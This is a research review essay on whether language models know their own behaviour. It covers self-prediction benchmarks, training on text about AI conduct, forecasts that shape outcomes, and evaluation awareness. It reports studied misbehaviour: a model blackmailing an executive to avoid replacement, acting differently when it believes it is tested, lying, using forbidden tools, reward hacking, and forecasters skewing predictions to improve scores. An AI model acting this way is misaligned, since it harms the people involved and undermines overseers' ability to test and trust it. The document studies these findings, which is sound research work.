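These experiments don't show privileged access. The researchers estimated the weights by fitting a regression to the models' choices, and any outsider with a record of those choices could do the same. The models' reports were informative, but less accurate than the regression. The preferences also belonged to characters the models were imitating, so a model that has learned what Macbeth wants in a flat may not have learned anything about its own character.

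### Retrieved facts or observation of a process

A model could report Macbeth's weights in two ways. Training might have stored something like "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model uses both to choose and to answer questions. Or the model might work through an imagined decision when asked and observe how much each attribute affects it. Plunkett and colleagues leave this open, and say that finetuning on choices may have taught the models to report the weights as a side effect. Singh and colleagues, who hold that introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, also note that the reports may be stored self-knowledge.

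Researchers could separate the two explanations by altering the activations while a model is making a decision, so that it temporarily weighs an attribute differently. The model's report of how much the attribute matters should follow the change if it is based on observing the process, and stay the same if it comes from a stored fact. Finetuning a model on descriptions taken from its own behavioural record, as in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), can't distinguish between the explanations because it puts the answer in the training data.

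If the aim is only to predict behaviour, a retrieved fact may be as useful as an observation, provided it stays up to date. It can become outdated, as it did in the repaired trivia models, where later training changed the models' self-descriptions more than their behaviour.

### Training on text about AI conduct

Descriptions can also influence behaviour, because a base model prompted to act as an AI assistant may do what it expects an AI assistant to do. This is why Hubinger and colleagues worried about models predicting malign AIs. Much of what people have written about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive people or seize power.

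In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The systems acted well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

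The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one, it was designing its successor and could make the new model loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
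|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI conduct added | 9% | 6% |

There is much stronger evidence that good examples help than that bad ones harm. After training on thousands of documents about each article scenario, all showing an AI choosing badly, the model picked the misaligned action 51% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen at random. The training had no effect on the textbook scenarios. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does harm, although filtering may also have removed knowledge the model needed to understand the scenarios.

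All four models then went through the same assistant training, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with bad examples also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, though bad examples added later in training did have a lasting effect. Good examples worked almost as well when the researchers added them only at the end of base training (15.2% misaligned choices after assistant training, against 13.2% when they added them throughout). Adding good examples lowered average scores on capability tests by two to four percentage points.

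There are several reasons to be cautious about the large effect. Choosing between two written options is close to predicting what an AI would do, and the synthetic documents directly taught the models what AIs do in such cases. The models were too weak for long tasks with tools, where they might behave differently. The assistant training also did little to counteract the documents, because its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous or toxic requests rather than deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and they had the resources to train each model only once.

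Good examples also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, but more specific text may do better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on models that had learned reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). When researchers trained the models on documents that separated reward hacking from bad behaviour in general, the wider misalignment disappeared.

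### Training on text about users

Descriptions of people can change a model's behaviour too. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) finetuned copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on sets of documents that described people using AI assistants for the same tasks but with different motives. In a policy brief about literature reviews, for example, researchers might want to make findings accessible to the public or to mislead their funders.

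The model trained on bad motives, which Kumar and colleagues call antisocial, attributed negative intent to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. In a simulation where five agents shared a limited resource, adding one antisocial agent led all 15 groups to exhaust it within a year, whereas 14 of 15 groups lasted the year with a prosocial agent instead. The changes in belief persisted when the researchers suppressed descriptions of the assistant's behaviour in the documents, so the models weren't simply copying that behaviour.

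Kumar and colleagues also had the models play a trust game. A model starts with \$10 and chooses how much to send to another player, who receives triple that amount and can return some of it. After seeing ten exchanges in which an AI user had returned money generously, the prosocial model sent about \$8.60 and the antisocial one \$3.70. Yet both expected to get about \$15 back if they sent the full \$10. A player who expected that and cared only about money would send everything, so the antisocial model's stated belief doesn't explain why it sent so little. The antisocial model also reported little trust in people on a questionnaire, but it sent strangers more money than the original model did. In these cases, training changed both the models' beliefs and their behaviour, but an outsider could not have predicted the behaviour from the beliefs.

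### When a forecast changes what it predicts

If text about AI affects how later models behave, a published forecast of their behaviour could help to make itself true. Suppose someone announces a probability $p$ for an event, and the announcement changes the event's actual probability to $f(p)$. The forecast is accurate only if

$$p = f(p)$$

A forecast that matches the outcome it leads to is called a fixed point. In an invented example, a forecast $p$ that the next generation of models will misbehave in some situation leads to an actual probability of $f(p)=0.1+0.5p$. This is 10% if the forecast is zero and rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point in the forecast. Solving $p=0.1+0.5p$ gives a fixed point of $p=0.2$. A forecast of 60% would lead to a rate of 40%, so it would be wrong even though it raised the rate. If each new forecast repeated the last observed rate, the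 sequence would run 60%, 40%, 30%, 25% and so on towards 20%.

There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether there will be a run on a bank. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. The relationship is

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the AI should publish.

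The Brier score does favour some of them. For a report of $p$ and an actual probability of $f(p)$, the earlier formula for the expected score becomes

$$\bigl(p-f(p)\bigr)^2 + f(p)\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr)$$

At a fixed point the first term is zero, which leaves $p(1-p)$. This is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Since lower scores are better, a forecaster choosing among accurate forecasts to improve its score would pick the one closest to 0% or 100%. It would therefore have an incentive to make the world more predictable, whether or not the result was good for anyone else.

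| Forecast of a bank run | Resulting probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is inaccurate, but it makes a run so likely that it scores better than any honest forecast. The same problem arises even when there is only one fixed point. With $f(p)=0.1+0.5p$, the expected score is $0.1+0.3p$. The honest forecast of 20% scores 0.16, while a forecast of zero scores a better 0.10, even though the event would still happen 10% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point strictly between 0% and 100%.

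A forecaster can also influence a decision instead of the event itself. In an example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, correct forecasts lead the decision-maker to choose an action with a 50% chance of some outcome, which gives the forecaster an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster falsely puts that chance at 20%, the decision-maker chooses another action with a 25% chance of the outcome, and the forecaster's expected score improves to about 0.19. The decision-maker never discovers that the forecast was false because they don't take the first action.

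### Whether training creates this incentive

These problems arise only if the forecaster takes its own influence into account when trying to improve its score. Ordinary pretraining scores a model against text that already exists, which its predictions can't change. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training methods that treat the outcome as given while adjusting the forecast can lead to fixed points without favouring the extreme ones. Which fixed point the forecast reaches then depends on where it starts. In the bank example, repeated adjustment moves a forecast of 50% down to 10% and one of 70% up to 90%.

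Bad expectations could similarly sustain themselves across generations of language models if each generation learned from text about the last, even if no model manipulated anything. The experiment by Tice and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because it covered only one generation and varied the amount of text about AI rather than an announced probability.

Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem for forecasters that do have the incentive. With two possible outcomes and a limit on how strongly the forecast affects them, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the best-scoring report as close to accurate as they like, but only with rules that penalise errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. No rule can guarantee this accuracy for three or more outcomes.

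*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) suggests rewarding the forecaster only when nobody reads its answer. This removes its incentive to influence readers, but its forecasts then describe what would happen if nobody read them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) considers a founder who asks about her start-up's chances, knowing that investors will also read the answer. A confident forecast would attract money, while a bleak one would drive it away. The paper proposes that the forecaster give a set of probabilities that accounts for these reactions, so that it doesn't have to choose which single probability to make accurate.

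## A test of self-prediction across nine behavioural benchmarks

A developer usually wants to know how often a model will do something, such as give in to a user who wrongly insists that it has made a mistake. Predicting a single answer doesn't show how often that happens, and a model that can describe a habit researchers have just trained into it may still describe its ordinary habits inaccurately. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways, and checked whether the predictions described the particular model or AI assistants in general.

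The researchers ran nine benchmarks on twelve entries from six companies. Six are small or mid-sized models. The other six are three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, once without reasoning and once with a little. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how a model behaved under a range of conditions, then compared fifteen ways of predicting those measurements. Some of these methods don't query the model.

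### From an exam subject to a score

In the sycophancy benchmark, for example, each condition is one subject from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, answers 20 questions in the subject, and the user then insists on a different option. The rate for that subject is the share of its right answers that the model abandons. If it got 16 questions right and abandoned four of those answers, the rate would be 25%.

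The simplest way to predict these rates is self-report, in which the researchers describe the situation and ask the model in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer. Llama answered 0 for every subject. In a version that gives it more information, Llama reads each question and the user's objection, then estimates the chance that it will change its answer. The average over the 20 questions is its prediction for the subject.

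The score is the correlation $r$ between predicted and measured rates across subjects. Llama's self-report gave the same answer for every subject, so it couldn't rank them and scored zero. Llama's predictions from the exact questions scored 0.20. The other models' average rate of backing down in each subject predicted Llama's rate better, scoring 0.37 without using any answers from Llama about itself.

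With fifteen methods and several wordings of each, some would do well by luck. Blandfort and Pawar therefore used one part of each benchmark (34 of the 57 subjects, in this case) to choose the wordings and kept the rest as a test set. They wrote down thirteen results they expected, then scored the test set once. Nine came out as expected, one partly did, and three did not.

### How much a model could know about itself

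A model can score low because it doesn't know its own habits, or because its measured behaviour leaves little to predict, for instance when the measurements are noisy. If a model backs down 30% of the time, a sample of 20 questions can easily put the rate at 20% or 40%. Blandfort and Pawar simulated repeating each measurement and calculated how well two repetitions would correlate. The square root of that correlation is the noise ceiling $c$, the score that a perfect predictor would get on average. They discarded combinations of model and benchmark where the repetitions correlated below 0.5 or the behaviour never varied, which left 93 of 108.

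Models may also all behave alike, in which case a model needs no self-knowledge to predict itself. Let $r_{\text{pool}}$ be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models. The share of its reliable variation that the others' behaviour leaves unexplained is

$$\text{self-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

For Llama's sycophancy, $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.37. If the noise ceiling were 0.8, the share would be $1-(0.37/0.8)^2\approx0.79$. The estimated share was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because models tend to do badly on the same subjects. It was about 0.97 for breaking an airline's booking rules, where models differ much more.

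These shares are upper limits on what self-knowledge could add, since a model may have stable quirks that it could never report. They are probably also somewhat too high, because the simulation starts from rates that already contain sampling error, which inflates the ceiling and therefore the share. Blandfort and Pawar use the shares only to rank the benchmarks, which seems appropriate.

### Removing the self from the question

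The most important control is the generic-agent question, in which the model receives the same information but predicts what capable AI agents in general would do. If a model has knowledge specific to itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general.

| Information supplied | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Another source with comparable information |
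|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' self-reports) |
| Its measured rates under other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact items, the difference between the self and generic versions was −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.03). A self-prediction score of 0.24 corresponds to only about 6% of the variation in the measured rates. The average of other models' measured behaviour scored 0.53, but using it requires testing those models under the same conditions first.

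The average of many other models' answers predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24), but averaging gives the other models an advantage because it cancels out individual errors. A fairer test is to compare how well each model's answers fit its own behaviour with how well the same answers fit other models' behaviour. On the test set, these correlations were 0.27 and 0.25. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the answers are generic, because both correlations use the same answers and neither benefits from averaging.

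The same problem affects the middle row of the table, since Claude Sonnet 4 may just be better at reading records. Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five. Predictions scored 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. The first three columns of figures below come from methods that use the exact items:

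| Behaviour measured | Own answers | Generic-agent question | Other models' answers about themselves | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic bias in decisions | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy on exam questions | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Abandoning right answers | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Choosing a wrong option that earns more points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
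| Breaking an airline's booking rules | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.24 | −0.09 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

Self-knowledge is easiest to detect where models differ most, as they do on the two airline benchmarks. On both, the models predicted better when asked about themselves. But other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour about as well or better, so the advantage probably doesn't come from knowledge specific to that model. Each of these correlations is also based on only seven conditions.

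When asked how an agent in general would respond, a model may imagine its own response to the test items and report that instead. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote everything before the final question in the third person, except the test items. Questions about the model itself and about a generic agent still scored almost the same (0.37 and 0.38 on development data).

Models asked to predict another named model's exam results, though, gave answers that fitted their own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). This suggests some self-simulation, even when models are asked about another model. But the finding came from the development data, and the advantage on exam accuracy that it was meant to explain nearly vanished on the test set.

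### Asking compared with running new tests

Scores of 0.24 or 0.28 are low, but the obvious alternative for a developer, running the model on fresh scenarios, scored lower. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 write new scenarios from the description of each condition, ran the model on them and used its behaviour there as the prediction. This method was their most expensive and scored 0.14. It did no better (0.11) when GPT-5.5 could also see real test items.

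The exception was the benchmark on blackmail and similar acts, where new scenarios scored 0.56, far above any way of asking models about their behaviour. Given only a short description, GPT-5.5 wrote scenarios that presented the harmful choice directly. When it could see the originals, it copied their format, an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that had led models to misbehave, and the score fell to 0.27. So self-prediction may be weak partly because behaviour on these benchmarks is hard to predict, even from what a model does in similar-looking situations.

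### The flattering bias

Naming the model as the subject changed its answers but did not make them more accurate. In the version where only the subject of the final question differed, 72% of individual self-reports were exactly zero, compared with 49% of answers about AI agents in general. A model asked about itself tends to answer with a policy, such as "I would not", whereas for a typical assistant it estimates a frequency and may explain that such systems give too much weight to a confident user.

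On the six benchmarks where a high rate means bad behaviour, models predicted that their own rate would be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves than for a generic agent, so the gap does not simply reflect a habit of giving low numbers about oneself. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory, but the confidence intervals are far from zero.

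The paper recommends the generic-agent question as the less biased of the two, and on average it is. With the exact items, answers about the self were 9 points too low and generic answers only 2 points too low. But the typical error was about the same size, 23 points for the self question and 24 for the generic one. On the points-earning benchmark, self-reports from a description were close to the true average, while generic answers were 31 points too high. A developer who switches to the generic question therefore reduces the average bias but doesn't get more accurate predictions for individual conditions.

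The bias could mean that models know their habits and hide them. Given only a description, every model predicted that it would never use the forbidden tool. Some denials became firmer when the prompt spelled out what counted as misbehaviour. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first predicted that it would choose the higher-scoring wrong answer 75% of the time, then lowered this to zero once the prompt explained how the benchmark measured the behaviour.

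To get round such denials, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive topics. They asked models how many behaviours on a list they would engage in, so the models never had to admit to any particular one. The resulting estimates were unrelated to the models' behaviour. One model gave informative answers ($r$ of about 0.47) about the forbidden tool when the question used slang and included a remark that models do this all the time, but the same wording failed with the other models. Models do seem to withhold some answers, but there is little sign that their denials hide detailed self-knowledge.

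### What survives the controls

One result suggests that the models' predictions contain some information specific to each model. Blandfort and Pawar removed whatever the other models' average behaviour could explain from both a model's predictions and its behaviour. What remained of the predictions from exact items still correlated with what remained of the behaviour, at 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from demographic bias and sycophancy. Self-reports from a description did not reliably add information beyond the other models' average.

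This remainder may not be self-knowledge. A model that reads a test item carefully may notice something that affects AI assistants in general but doesn't show up in the average of this particular set of models. If asking a model about itself drew on extra knowledge, the difference between its self answer and its generic answer should track the difference between its behaviour and that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar checked this on development data for four pairs of questions and found correlations from −0.03 to 0.05.

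The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than those of the smaller models. On the four benchmarks suitable for comparison, they scored 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. That interval allows for a modest improvement, even one larger than the researchers had hoped to rule out. Across all twelve entries, more capable models tended to give better self-reports ($r=0.48$), but with so few entries this could easily be chance. Reasoning improved GPT-5.5's and DeepSeek V4 Pro's predictions from the exact items, but it improved their answers to the generic-agent question even more.

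### Training models on their own record

If models lack this knowledge, perhaps they can be taught it. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four open models, each on its own measured answers to yes-or-no questions about 151 kinds of behaviour. They wanted each model to predict its acquiescence gap for each kind, meaning how much more readily it affirms the behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no". They chose this measure because models differ much more on it than on their overall rates of agreement.

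For kinds of behaviour not in the training set, the correlation between predicted and actual gaps rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The actual gaps also changed, by 27 percentage points in Llama and by 4 to 12 in the other three models, so an accurate self-prediction again has to be a fixed point, meaning that it matches how the model behaves after being trained to make it.

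Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a finetuned model's self-descriptions may partly reflect its behaviour before finetuning. Their figures support this for Qwen2.5-72B, whose predictions matched its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). They say the same of Llama, but in their table its predictions matched the new behaviour (0.93) better than the old (0.74). The other two models show almost no difference. The claim that finetuning changed the models' behaviour is well supported, but the claim that it left their self-descriptions out of date is much less so.

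The finetuning also made Gemma 4 31B more typical, which could be mistaken for self-knowledge. Its self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41 on the correlation scale, but other models' behaviour also predicted Gemma's better than before, by 0.12. Subtracting this effect leaves a gain of 0.29 for Gemma and between 0.07 and 0.14 for the other three models. Self-reports about exam accuracy and sycophancy did not improve consistently.

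### Single answers and rates

These results seem to conflict with those of Binder and colleagues, whose models learned to predict features of their own answers. Blandfort and Pawar repeated that kind of training, with 30,000 examples per model, and tested what else it improved:

| Before → after training on single answers | Predicting a feature of one answer | Self-report of rates, $r$ | Rates from exact items, $r$ |
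|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.23 → 0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.40 → 0.33 |

They offer this hypothesis as an explanation. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain much of what its answer will be, so finetuning only has to teach it to read that information out. A rate across many situations depends on how the model would respond in each one, so no single pass through the model contains it. Finetuning can then only teach the rate as a fact about the situations in the training data, and that fact won't extend to others.

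This fits the middle column of figures better than the last column. In the exact-items method, the model considers one item at a time and the researchers' software averages the results. A model that had become better at simulating its response to a single prompt should have improved with this method, but no model clearly did. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the remaining difficulty is that a model's responses to the same item vary randomly. But in the original experiment, this kind of training also taught models to predict how their answers would vary from one sample to the next.

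A simpler reading is that the skill is narrow, as it was in the original experiment. Predicting the second word of a reply may not help a model predict that it will back down in an argument. There is also evidence against the stronger claim. Plunkett and colleagues' models learned to report weights that governed many choices, even for decision-makers left out of the training on reports. Finetuning can therefore sometimes teach a model to describe a general tendency it has not been told about.

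Blandfort and Pawar propose, but have not run, several experiments that would help settle the matter. One would have the model write out its answer to each item before judging it. If predictions then improved, that would mean models can simulate themselves but don't do so unprompted. Another would train a probe to estimate a model's rates from its activations, which would show whether the model lacks the information or has it but doesn't report it.

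### When stated preferences predict conduct

Other researchers have found much closer agreement between what models say and what they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute asked five frontier models which entity they preferred in every pairing of 72. In separate queries, they asked which of two entities a user should donate to. Each model's preference ranking correlated with the ranking from its donation advice at 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less, though nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

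The link was weaker on tasks other than recommendations. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would earn money for one of the entities. Two models were more accurate when the money went to an entity they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship. Even for the model with the strongest correlation, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between its favourite and least favourite entities. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks with tools, but they had too few tasks to detect a small one.

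"Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question, so the near-perfect correlation shows that the models' preferences are stable but is weaker evidence that they guide other behaviour. The result also lacks the kind of comparison that *Strangers to Themselves* depends on, a test of whether another model's preferences would have predicted the advice just as well. They might have, because *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post on models' preferences between outcomes such as lives saved, describes those preferences as generally similar across models.

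Even when a model's choices are consistent, the preferences behind them may not influence its other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single preference ranking to each of seven models in each of four domains. The rankings predicted 94% of new choices of the same kind, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and what models do.

The agreement between models' stated preferences and their choices also depends on whether they may decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 24 models. When models could stay neutral while stating their preferences but had to make a choice later, the correlation rose substantially, because the neutral option excluded weak preferences. When they could also abstain from the later choice, so many did that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

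Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct challenge in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They argue that earlier studies failed to link self-reports to behaviour because they used broad personality traits, which predict specific acts poorly in people as well. They gave eleven models questionnaires about a particular task, asking, for example, whether the model intended to turn over cards cautiously in a gambling game. The model then did the task in the same conversation. Broad personality traits did not predict behaviour, but the task-specific answers correlated with it at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about as strongly as people's stated intentions correlate with what they do.

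Much of this depended on the shared conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the test with the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the models' questionnaire answers stayed fairly stable between the two set-ups, but their behaviour in one was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. This is probably because filling in the questionnaire influenced what the models did next. On implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to be fair gave more stereotyped responses. Honesty was the only clear case in which self-reports predicted behaviour in the direction they claimed when the model could not see them at the time. Even so,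 only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a significant positive correlation across the tasks as a whole.

The two studies also test self-reports differently. Kocielnik and colleagues varied a model's settings, such as its temperature and system prompt, along with the wording of the questionnaire, and checked whether behaviour changed to match. Blandfort and Pawar kept the model fixed and varied the situation. A model might correctly report that a system prompt has made it more cautious but fail to predict in which exam subjects it gives way to pressure. Llama 3.3 70B did well on the first kind of test but, for sycophancy, answered zero every time on the second. The studies overlap most closely in testing sycophancy with the question and the behaviour in separate conversations, and there neither found that self-reports tracked behaviour. Neither Kocielnik and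 colleagues nor Slama and colleagues included a generic-agent question, so the correlations they found may come from knowledge that any assistant has.

### Limits of the evidence

The evidence that models give generic self-descriptions is strongest for short exchanges. On the agentic benchmarks, the "exact items" include only the opening of a task, and a model may fail to foresee the rest because long interactions are hard for anyone to forecast. A single percentage is also a crude way to express what a model might know about when and why it behaves in some way. The frontier models used little or no reasoning, and several behaved so well on the agentic tests that there was no variation to predict. All nine benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the items or discussions of them in training. That should have made prediction easier, so it doesn't explain the poor results.

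Blandfort and Pawar also can't tell whether recognising a test affected a model's behaviour. If a frontier model doesn't blackmail anyone in a benchmark because it has noticed that the scenario is artificial, that result is a poor test of its claim that it would never blackmail anyone.

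## Models' judgements of whether they are being tested

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". OpenAI reports that it has already influenced the results of tests for misbehaviour. To predict a model's behaviour from its belief that it is being tested, an observer also needs to know how the model acts on that belief.

### Asking for a verdict

The simplest way to elicit the belief is to ask. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts to classify. Of these, 413 came from tests and 333 from ordinary use, such as public collections of chats and coding sessions. After each transcript the model answered up to five questions, for example whether the output was likely to go to a user or to be scored by evaluators. If $v_k$ is 1 when the model answers question $k$ with "evaluation" and 0 when it doesn't,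 its score for the transcript is

$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

A model that answers "evaluation" to four of five questions scores 0.8. Despite its name, the score is the share of answers that are "evaluation", and the model never states a probability.

The scores ranked tests above ordinary use fairly well. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed families. Li and colleagues started from an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which Needham and colleagues (2025) found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents using tools. The two benchmarks used different transcripts and questions, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 does not reliably measure progress. Li and colleagues did not test people on their transcripts, so it is unknown whether a careful human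 reader would do better than the models.

The verdicts are much less impressive as probabilities. Three frontier models had an average P(eval) above 0.83 on a selection of benchmarks, which is reasonable. But when six models judged real coding sessions, their average was about 0.5, and it should have been close to zero. Suppose a model flags 85% of tests and 50% of real conversations, and 1% of all its conversations are tests. The share of flagged conversations that really are tests is then

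$$\frac{0.01\times0.85}{0.01\times0.85+0.99\times0.50}\approx 0.017$$

or less than 2%. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't register this bias. Li and colleagues chose it partly for that reason, since a question that mentions evaluation may itself make a model suspicious. That makes sense for measuring an ability. For predicting conduct, though, the false alarms matter, because a model that acts on its verdict will act on the wrong ones too. They also occur without a leading question. The writer of a forum post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit a non-fiction newsletter about recent events, and its summarised reasoning treated the request as a "purely fictional scenario".

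Whether a model says it is being tested also depends on how the question is worded. On two benchmarks built from practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "evaluation" when asked about the motivation behind the interaction (0.00 to 0.05), but nearly always did when asked about the interaction's origin (above 0.89). Both answers are defensible, because a test can contain useful work. Still, the difference makes it hard to claim that every question measures the same belief about being tested.

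Models show little sign of special insight into whether they are being tested. Judges gave almost the same average score to real sessions produced by their own model family (0.50) as to those from other families (0.52), and all judges found sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. They seem to react to features of the text that any reader could see.

### Remarks and probes

Asking a model whether it is being tested can plant the idea, so researchers also look for unprompted remarks in its chain of thought, such as "This appears to be a test". A second model usually reads the reasoning and flags these remarks. Their frequency varies widely. Li and colleagues cite a study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that found them in up to a third of runs in some tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test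 and found no sign of awareness in at least 94% of each model's responses.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam said it might be in a test during safety tests and during ordinary traffic. The rate in ordinary traffic provides a baseline, because it shows how often the model suspects a test when there isn't one. The report also cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

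Probes are meant to catch such silent recognition. Heidari and colleagues recorded each model's activations on 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other an AI evaluator. The average difference in activations between the two gives a direction, and a new prompt's position along it is the probe's score. At the best layer, this score separated real chats from honesty-test prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, although at some layers it did worse than chance. Test questions also differ from real chats in topic and style, so the probe may pick up text that looks like a test even if the model hasn't concluded that it is being tested.

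The probe's scores barely predicted which prompts would lead to a remark. The highest rank correlation was 0.19, in Qwen3-32B. This is partly because remarks were rare. Only about 5% of Qwen3-32B's responses contained any sign of awareness, so even a probe that ranked all of them on top would reach a correlation of only about 0.39. But rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because in four of the six models the best correlation was lower than random directions in the activations could achieve. An observer who relies on remarks may therefore reach a different conclusion about a response than one who relies on a probe.

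### Blackmail in a scenario the model calls real

The best-known evidence that a model's belief about whether it is being tested affects its behaviour comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Claude Opus 4 played an email agent at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers had written the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to avoid replacement. In one version, they told the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and asked it to consider which before proceeding.

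| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Share of 500 runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| It was an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not given |

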